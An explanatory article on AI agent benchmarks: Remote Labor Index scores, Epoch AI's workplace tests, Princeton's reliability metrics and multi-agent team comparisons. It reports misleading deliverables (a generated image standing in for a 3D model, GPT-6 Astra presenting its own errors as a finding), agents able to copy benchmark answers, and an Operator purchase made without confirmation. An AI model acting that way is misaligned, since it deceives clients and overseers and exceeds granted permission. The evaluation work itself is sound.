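The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, shows what three agents delivered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model consisted of crude, misshapen blocks with no surface materials. The agent had made the picture with an image generator, so the picture did not show the model. A client might have liked the picture and discovered the problem only when a contractor asked for the model.

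The newer AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the strongest. The Center for AI Safety still concluded that a client would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work, and the scoring rules gave no credit for the parts it got right.

### The scores from October 2025 to November 2026

In October 2025, Manus had the highest score. It is a commercial agent that had produced most of its work for the benchmark that June. Claude Opus 4.5 later passed it with 3.75%, and the highest score published before July 2026 was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork scaffold. In July 2026, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5, but the Center for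 AI Safety's post and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* both list 15.8%.

The 41.3% comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen that reproduces the top five of the November ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 came first, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 17.1%.

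| Results published | Leading agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one project apart, so their order means nothing. Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be due to chance. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval would be about 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2 and about 12% to 21% for Fable 5.

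According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety announced the November result on X and said that the score doubles every three months. This fits the first and last scores in the series, since four doublings in a little over a year would take 2.5% to 40%. The Center added that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, which Welingelichte Kringen rightly calls a prediction. The score can double only once more, to about 83%, and the remaining projects may be harder than the ones agents have already completed.

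A single score at the bottom of a scale is a poor basis for predicting the next one. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems were "far from capable" of doing the varied work of remote freelancers on their own. That was a fair description of agents that failed at least 97% of the projects, but it would have been badly wrong as a forecast for 2026.

### Better models or better scaffolds

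The organisers changed many things besides the models between October 2025 and July 2026. In the first round, most models ran in general-purpose scaffolds, one of which ended sessions after an hour by default. Agents could spend up to $30 per project but spent only $2.34 on average.

By July, the Center for AI Safety was running Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the scaffolds the two companies sell to programmers. Each agent had a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. It could work for up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

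The Center also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic has no more objections or the money runs out. The Center says this improves the results but doesn't say by how much.

Some direct evidence suggests that the scaffold affects how many projects an agent completes. In October 2025, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The difference is two projects, so it's weak evidence about the size of the effect.

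The evidence that better models help is stronger. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code, where Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but mainly because its tokens were more expensive. In November, Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1. Agents still had up to 24 hours per project, so if the organisers used the same scaffold for both, most of this difference comes from the model.

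The July results include no older model in the new setup, so they don't show how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 2.1% in 2025, with the critic, the software and the longer time limit would show how much the setup contributes. Without such a run, crediting both is reasonable. A design studio that buys access to Fable 5.2 without giving it 3D software or a critic should expect worse results.

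If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project in July, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. The real figure was lower because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it. Neither figure includes the time a client takes to find out which projects are good.

### Which projects succeed and how the others fail

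In 2025, agents succeeded mostly in audio, image, writing and data projects. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and joined voice recordings to opening and closing music. Manus produced two Halloween advertisements for Facebook from recipe photographs and prescribed text. Agents also wrote acceptable reports and programmed interactive charts. These projects usually require a single file or a small program, which the agent can produce mostly by writing text or code or by calling an image generator.

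To classify the failures, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written comments from roughly 400 evaluations into four categories. A deliverable could fall into more than one.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Files that are empty or won't open |
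| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Anyone who opened the files would have noticed many of these faults. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking requires looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. An agent that writes code for a web game can confirm that the code runs without noticing that the game looks amateurish.

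Later agents make subtler mistakes. In another July project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, a pointed oval. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier agents and looked convincing at first, but the small metal claws that hold the stone had a crude, rounded design that no professional would deliver. In a 60-second advertisement for a tree-care company, newer models produced smoother animation that followed the recorded voice more closely, but the result still fell short of professional quality.

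Errors take longer to find when the work is better. Judges in 2025 needed only 11.4 minutes per project on average, partly because so many errors were glaring. A client who receives the ring has to know where to look for flaws. Automated checking doesn't yet solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.25%.

The shares in the table describe agents from 2025 and may no longer hold. Welingelichte Kringen names audio, images, reports and data as the work that AI does best, but that list comes from Scale AI's earlier findings. An agent that completed 99 projects must have succeeded in more kinds of work than one that completed six, but the ranking alone doesn't show which kinds.

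The length of a project is a poor guide to whether an agent can complete it. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI, which holds reasonably well for programming. In the July results, however, agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the professionals' working time increased. The agents could not reliably write down a short tune by ear, which takes a musician little time, but they produced some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A company that gives an agent all its short jobs and keeps the long ones for its staff could therefore divide the work badly.

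### Other tests of professional work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests agents on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

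Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. An agent would have to meet all of a task's requirements before Epoch could hand it over. Hong and colleagues say that if an employee had submitted this work, they would have rejected every task or sent it back for changes.

One of the failures shows how an agent can meet many requirements and still produce something harmful. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the report contained a result, but that result came from the agent's own mistake, and anyone who read only the report might have believed it.

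Epoch's 65% and the Remote Labor Index's 17.9% for Fable 5.1 therefore don't conflict, because the first counts requirements met and the second counts finished projects. The chances multiply here as they do over the steps of a run, so an agent with a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. In practice the requirements are not independent, but there is still a large gap between the share of requirements met and the share of projects finished. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports results from AA-Briefcase, which tests whether agents can piece together information from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, yet it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

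*How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to have agents do his own job in February 2026. They failed every task. Epoch's results have since improved, but despite the large rise in the Remote Labor Index, none of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 can satisfy a client on two in five freelance projects, but Epoch's work depends more on judgement.

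A different model leads on Agents' Last Exam, another test of multi-step professional tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points more than Fable 5.2, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. The score gives partial credit, so the lead doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra finished more tasks. The two averages also cover different sets of tasks, because GPT-6.2 Astra's includes all 122 and Fable 5.2's leaves out nine in which a substitute model had stepped in. Fable 5.2's average could move by several points in either direction, depending on how it would have done on those nine. The cost difference is so large that it probably matters more to a buyer than the score difference.

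The choice of tasks is also disputed. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which presents a competing benchmark, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that Agents' Last Exam is wrong to select fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They would rather test fields where the strongest models are worth their price, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. Their argument makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it is less useful to an ordinary company that wants to know whether an agent can do its paperwork.

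### From finished projects to whole jobs

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to accompany greater usefulness, but they note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over a digital profession from start to finish.

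The bathroom project shows how much of a designer's job the test leaves out. By the time the agent receives the brief, someone has found the client, discussed what they want, visited the apartment and written down the requirements. The agent's task ends at delivery, but a real client may then dislike all three designs or learn from the contractor that a pipe is in the way. Designers also choose which commissions to accept, and they are responsible if something goes wrong.

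Agents could score higher or lower on an index that covered all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on contact with people, which may well be harder for agents. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little. Customer service was excluded too, so neither 2.5% nor 41.3% estimates how well a refund agent would do.

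Counting projects also gives small jobs the same weight as large ones. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. And a client can't tell from an average whether their own project will succeed. A client who orders ten projects from an agent with a 41% success rate still has to inspect all ten and find a person to redo about six.

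Companies can hand over individual tasks to agents long before an agent could do a whole job. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. They still design more complicated graphics themselves because Fable 5.1, even with many examples of Epoch's style, put so much information into one graphic that it communicated nothing clearly.

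## Repeated runs, rephrased requests and faults in Princeton's reliability study

Epoch AI gave each model only one attempt at each task, so its results don't show how consistently the models work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested this in 15 models. The researchers repeated each task, rephrased it, made the agent's tools fail and asked the agent how confident it was. The models range from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, and include OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

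### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found four concerns that recur in how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other dangerous industries assess their systems. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it copes when the wording of a request, the format of the data or the state of its tools changes. Predictability is whether its stated confidence predicts its results. Safety depends on how often it breaks the rules of its job and how much harm it does when it does. The study does not cover deliberate attacks.

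Engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think agents aren't ready for this definition, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure and nobody can list the requests an agent will receive. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more optimistic and would apply the classical methods to any AI system whose developers state the failures, the operating conditions and the evidence together. The Princeton position seems right for a general assistant that browses the web. The engineering definition is easier to apply to an agent that handles a shop's returns, since the shop knows roughly which requests it gets and can usually tell whether a refund was correct.

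### Two agents that both average 80%

Take the two kinds of refund agent described earlier, both with an 80% success rate. Agent A always solves eight of its ten cases and never the other two, while agent B has an 80% chance on every case. The Princeton study separates them with a measure called outcome consistency:

C_out = the average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task. A task the agent always or never solves scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. All ten of agent A's tasks score 1. Each of agent B's tasks scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

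The measures pass^k and pass@k separate the two agents as well. With five runs per task, they come out as follows.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 0.80 | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 |
| pass@5 (at least one succeeds) | 0.80 | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 |

Agent A is easier to run unsupervised, since staff can take over the two kinds of case it always fails. But agent B is the better choice wherever an easy check can catch a wrong result before it does harm. Agent B can then try again, and it will solve nearly every case within five attempts, while agent A will keep failing the same two kinds. Programmers with good automated tests can often check results this way, but a shop that lets an agent send refunds usually can't.

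With only a few runs, an erratic agent looks more consistent than it is. Over five runs, agent B will sometimes succeed every time by luck and score 1 on that task, so its expected score is about 0.49. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would still score 0.2 on average.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the results, explains that the preprint's consistency formula was wrong. It gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, so an agent that solved a task four times in five scored no better than one that solved it half the time. Consistency scores from the preprint are therefore not comparable with the corrected ones. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' announcement, describes the preprint and its 14 models.

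Outcome consistency is one of three equal parts of the consistency score. The second compares the mix and order of the agent's actions from run to run. The third, the resource score, is based on how much cost, time and the number of calls vary. A resource score of 0.70 corresponds to a typical variation of about 36% around the mean.

### Robustness and confidence as formulas

Robustness is a ratio of two success rates, which the study calls accuracies:

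R = the smaller of (accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions) and 1

Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness separately for tool faults, changed data formats and rephrased requests, then average the three. If an agent solves 80% of tasks as originally worded and 72% when they are rephrased, its robustness to rephrasing is 72/80, or 0.90. The ratio only measures the drop in the agent's success rate, so an agent that solves few tasks can still get a perfect score. It also doesn't change if an agent fails five tasks it had solved before and solves five it had failed, because the total stays the same.

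For predictability, the study compares the agent's confidence with its results in three ways. Calibration sorts the runs into groups by confidence and measures the gap in each group:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of runs in group b, N is the total, ȳ_b is the group's success rate and c̄_b is its average confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* specifies ten groups of equal width. If an agent reports 90% confidence in every refund and gets 60% of them right, the gap is 0.3 and the agent's calibration is 0.7.

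An agent could be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in finding mistakes. If it reports 80% confidence in every case and gets 80% right, its calibration is 1, but the shop learns nothing about which refunds to check. Discrimination measures that ability by pairing each success with each failure:

P_AUROC = pairs in which the success had the higher confidence ÷ all pairs

Discrimination is the share of pairs, each with one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident in the success. Ties count as half. Suppose an agent handles two refunds correctly, with confidence of 90% and 70%, and gets two wrong, with confidence of 80% and 60%. The correct refund has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so discrimination is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

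The third measure, the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and the study uses it alone as the predictability score.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately:

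S = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

S_comp is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, so 1 − S_comp is the probability of a violation. S_harm is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, with a minor violation scored as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts.

Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint, because averaging safety into the overall score would hide rare disasters. If safety were a fourth equal part of the score, an agent that did serious harm in one task out of a hundred would lose only 0.0025 points, which a slight improvement in response times could offset.

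The safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because one serious violation in a hundred tasks lowers it as much as four minor ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on customer-service tasks, although it broke a rule in 6.4% of them, with an average severity of 0.6. Medium violations count as 0.5, so at least one must have been serious. A shop would want to read that case in full before looking at any score.

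An agent that stops and asks for help is harder to score. Pan, Hong and Xie count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. But much of the Princeton study scores success by whether the final database matches a target. An agent that needlessly refers a refund request to a person therefore fails the task, as does one that pays the wrong customer, and the two differ only in their safety scores.

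### How the tests worked

The study tests agents on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark. The GAIA questions have short answers, which an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The easiest take one or two steps and the hardest six or more. The airline tasks involve cancellations, refunds and booking changes, and earlier researchers had verified their answers.

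Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero to minimise randomness in its choice of words. The runs still differed, because busy servers group and round their calculations differently from moment to moment. On *τ-bench*, the simulated customer may also add some variation. A company that uses a higher temperature could well see less consistent behaviour than the researchers did.

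OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five rephrased versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. The rephrased tasks don't always match the originals in difficulty. One GAIA task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one of the published variations, the user mentions that the tower is in France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

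To change the data formats, the researchers renamed fields, rearranged responses and turned times like 14:00 into 2:00 PM. Their test of tool faults was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. The test software marked calls for a fault at that rate, but then allowed up to three recovery attempts, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. In the published pseudocode, the software makes these attempts itself. All three fail only about one time in ten, so roughly 2% of calls would return an error that the agent had to handle.

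After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of each run and looked for broken rules. On the airline tasks, it checked whether the agent had changed a booking without permission, got an amount wrong, skipped an identity check or let the customer talk it out of following the policy.

### How much reliability improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that new models released over 24 months brought only small gains in reliability. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Their overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

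Whether that counts as small depends partly on how the score works. All 15 agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99 for robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, so that third had little room to rise. The best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score, less than half the weakest agent's shortfall of 0.31. That is slower progress than in accuracy, but more than "small" suggests.

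GPT-5.5 had an average accuracy of 71.1% but scored 0.72 for consistency, the same as the least accurate agent. Its outcome consistency was lower than that agent's, at 0.71 against 0.80, because an agent that fails most tasks tends to fail the same ones every time. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score, so an agent that went from agent A's behaviour to agent B's would lose just 0.07, even though the shop would then have to check every kind of refund it handled.

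Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* allow a closer comparison of an old model with a recent one. Princeton also gives scores for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, four months before GPT-5.5.

| Score on the airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
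| Robustness to rephrasing | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Claude 3 Haiku solved 20.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 79.5%. The robustness ratio means little for an agent that solves few tasks to begin with, as the older model's perfect score shows.

The differences in outcome consistency are tiny. The published percentages fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks better than the five the study describes. For example, 79.5% is 62 of 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 gave mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, and a difference of one task is not evidence of progress.

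GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA, scoring 0.61 against 0.84 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can approach a question in many ways. Harder GAIA questions also made costs less predictable for most models. The effect of difficulty on consistency of success varied by model. Some became more consistent on hard questions, probably because they failed them every time.

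Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a more capable model knows more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always pick the same one. That sounds plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

### Rephrased requests and tool faults

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Only two kept that much when requests were rephrased, and the worst kept 76%. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a more serious problem than a typo.

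The fault test was mild, which explains at least some of the difference. An agent that makes ten calls would meet an error in only about one run in five, and can often repeat the call. Most of the injected faults were also easy to detect, because they appeared as timeouts, server errors, lost connections or warnings about too many requests. A rephrased request affects the run from the first step and gives no such warning. The results therefore show that rephrasing is a real weakness, but not that agents would cope with serious failures in a company's computer systems.

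Rephrasing requests hurts performance more on some tasks than on others. GPT-5.5 lost nothing on the airline tasks, and its average of 0.95 over both benchmarks implies about 0.90 on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few tools to choose from. On the open web, a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, which then affects everything it does afterwards. A refund agent should behave more like the airline agent, as long as the shop gives it a short list of tools and clear rules for using them.

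### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

Calibration improved more clearly than anything else in the study except safety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that training has made recent models less overconfident. The scores of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks suggest a simpler explanation, that the newer model was no less confident but succeeded often enough to justify most of its confidence. The study's plots show every agent as overconfident on these tasks. If each model was overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku and 90% for GPT-5.5.

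The same effect raises the predictability score. An agent that always reports 90% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.43 if it completes 30% of its tasks correctly and 0.83 if it completes 80% correctly, though its confidence never distinguishes successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one clearly isn't. Training may still have helped in other ways, since Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, and rising accuracy alone wouldn't lower the confidence a model reports.

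Discrimination matters more for a shop. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 refunds wrong and an employee has time to check the 20 in which it was least confident. The employee will find about four of the mistakes if the agent's confidence is no better than chance at telling them from correct refunds, and all 20 if its discrimination is perfect.

Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks, but most models' confidence still did not help pick out cases to hand over. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 showed a modest ability to do this. GPT-5.5's respectable score of 0.72 seems to be based on only about 16 failed runs. Discrimination has hardly improved on GAIA since 2024, and some of the most recent models are worse than older ones.

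Agents in the study also gave their confidence scores only after finishing the task. For a refund, that would be too late to stop the payment, unless the shop holds each payment until someone has seen the score. Asking for the score just before the payment would be more useful, but an agent might rate itself differently then.

Safety improved markedly. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of the airline tasks, ten times as often as GPT-5.5. Across all models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

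### How errors add up over many steps

Inconsistent behaviour does more harm in long tasks. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all succeed is pⁿ, which is the formula behind the earlier estimate for a ten-step run. With p at 95%, a 20-step run succeeds 36% of the time. To finish nine in ten such runs, an agent would need to get about 99.5% of its steps right.

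This estimate can rise sharply if the agent fixes its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake in 5% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Better error messages could therefore help a refund agent as much as a better model would.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands what the customer wants may get every step wrong. In the extreme case, 95% of runs would go perfectly and 5% would fail from start to finish. Each step would still succeed 95% of the time, but so would the whole run, however long it was.

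Clustering makes a second agent's check less useful. If two agents each miss 5% of bad refunds and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% will get past both when one checks the other's work. But Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so two copies of one model could miss many of the same refunds.

METR's time horizons show that agents can manage only much shorter tasks when the required success rate rises. In METR's results from May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about three hours.

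If failures struck at a constant rate per hour of work, as the formula assumes for steps, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or roughly five hours. METR's figure is three hours. At a constant failure rate, 80% success on three-hour tasks would predict only 30% success on 16-hour tasks, but the model managed about half. Repairs could explain this, although it's also possible that a task that takes a person five times as long isn't five times as hard for a model. The 16 hours is a lower bound close to the limit of METR's tests, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

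A company also can't tell from an 80% horizon which of the two agents in the refund example it is getting. The horizon combines results from different tasks of similar length, so the model may fail some of them every time. An 80% success rate is still a low standard for handling money. A shop that can accept one wrong refund in a hundred would need a 99% horizon, which would be about eight minutes of skilled work at a constant failure rate.

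### Is a separate measure of reliability necessary?

Better models will do more to solve the problem by themselves than Rabanser and colleagues suggest, at least for outcome consistency. They accept that an agent that succeeds every time is consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence in every answer, but they say this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy. The room for inconsistent outcomes shrinks well before that. An agent that averages 80% accuracy can score as low as 0.36 for outcome consistency, but the minimum is 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

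However, none of the 15 agents averaged more than 80.0%. A high score on the original wording also wouldn't show how an agent handles requests written by real customers, and its few remaining failures could still be expensive. So reliability is still worth measuring, although the case for a separate consistency score will weaken if accuracy keeps rising.

Variation can also be useful. Someone who asks an agent for ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and Rabanser and colleagues tell users to leave out any measure that conflicts with their purpose. Trajectory consistency is the most likely one to leave out. The study found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, which the researchers interpret as a weakness in planning. Some of the gap between the two results is unavoidable, because runs with the same order of actions must have the same mix,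 but runs with the same mix can differ in order. Different orders are also often harmless. A refund agent must verify the customer first, but it can then read the returns policy and look up the purchase in either order. The shop can test directly whether the agent verifies the customer first.

A bigger problem is that the study uses only two benchmarks, which cover little of what agents do. GPT-5.5's overall reliability was 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on the airline tasks, and that gap of 0.10 is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 15 agents. A shop that relies on the average could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

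Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so a fault in the scaffold can be mistaken for a trait of the model. They found that agents had access to the GAIA answers in a file on the test machine or on public websites, and that a missing component made every task with an Excel file fail. Both faults would have raised outcome consistency, because an agent that copies the answer or can't open the spreadsheet gets the same result on every run. The researchers corrected both faults for the final version and plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as well.

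The researchers also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of real failures, such as when OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without waiting for the user to confirm it. A test of whether the agent asks before spending money might have caught this. But the claim rests on hindsight, since the researchers didn't run these tests on Operator before it failed, and such a test finds only violations of rules that somebody thought to write down.

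The Princeton results end with models from May 2026 and don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which did well on freelance projects. Newer rankings exist, but they measure less. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different model providers, runs the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench* mainly to see how much results vary between providers. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 ranked first with 80.0%. The ranking gives accuracy and its spread, but doesn't include rephrased requests or the agents' own ratings of their confidence.

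## Teams of agents compared with single agents

Every agent in the Princeton study worked alone. Some developers instead divide a task among several agents, hoping that the team will get more done or that its members will catch one another's mistakes. But the team loses performance, time or money because its members have to share information and combine their work. Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that teams' success rates ranged from 70.0% lower than a single agent's to 80.8% higher.

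### How the comparison worked

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four team structures described at the start. Each team had three working agents.

| Structure | How the agents work | Turns per task | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One loop with the whole history | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
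| Decentralised | Three agents debate the task in three rounds | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinator divides the work and reviews the results, for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, with some direct exchange between the other agents | 44.3 | 45.2% |

They ran these five structures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5. Each combination of model, structure and benchmark counts as one configuration. Four benchmarks gave 180 configurations. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by the time they ran two more, so those added only 80, for a total of 260.

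All configurations had the same tools and task instructions. Kim and colleagues also tried to equalise computing by allowing each team member fewer steps than a single agent, but this probably didn't work. They report an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt for every structure, yet also report less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens for centralised teams as for single agents. Since the two had almost the same success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also suggest that the teams used more computing, since a single agent could take ten steps, while the three agents in a centralised team could take 45 between them, not counting the coordinator's.

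Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from extra computing. A team that makes more searches or reads more text than the single agent may also do better because it has more information, and the comparison can't separate that from better teamwork. Ao and colleagues raised this problem earlier in 2026, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to control for it in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 events in five different structures, without web search. No difference between any two structures remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, although 100 questions are too few to detect small differences.

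### Where teams gained and where they lost

The results depended mostly on the task. The changes in the following table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the 80.8% rise on financial questions is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analysing companies' finances | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
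| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office work such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing reported software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did somewhat better than single agents on web research (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%, so a company that chose a task and a team structure at random could expect to pay several times as much for no improvement.

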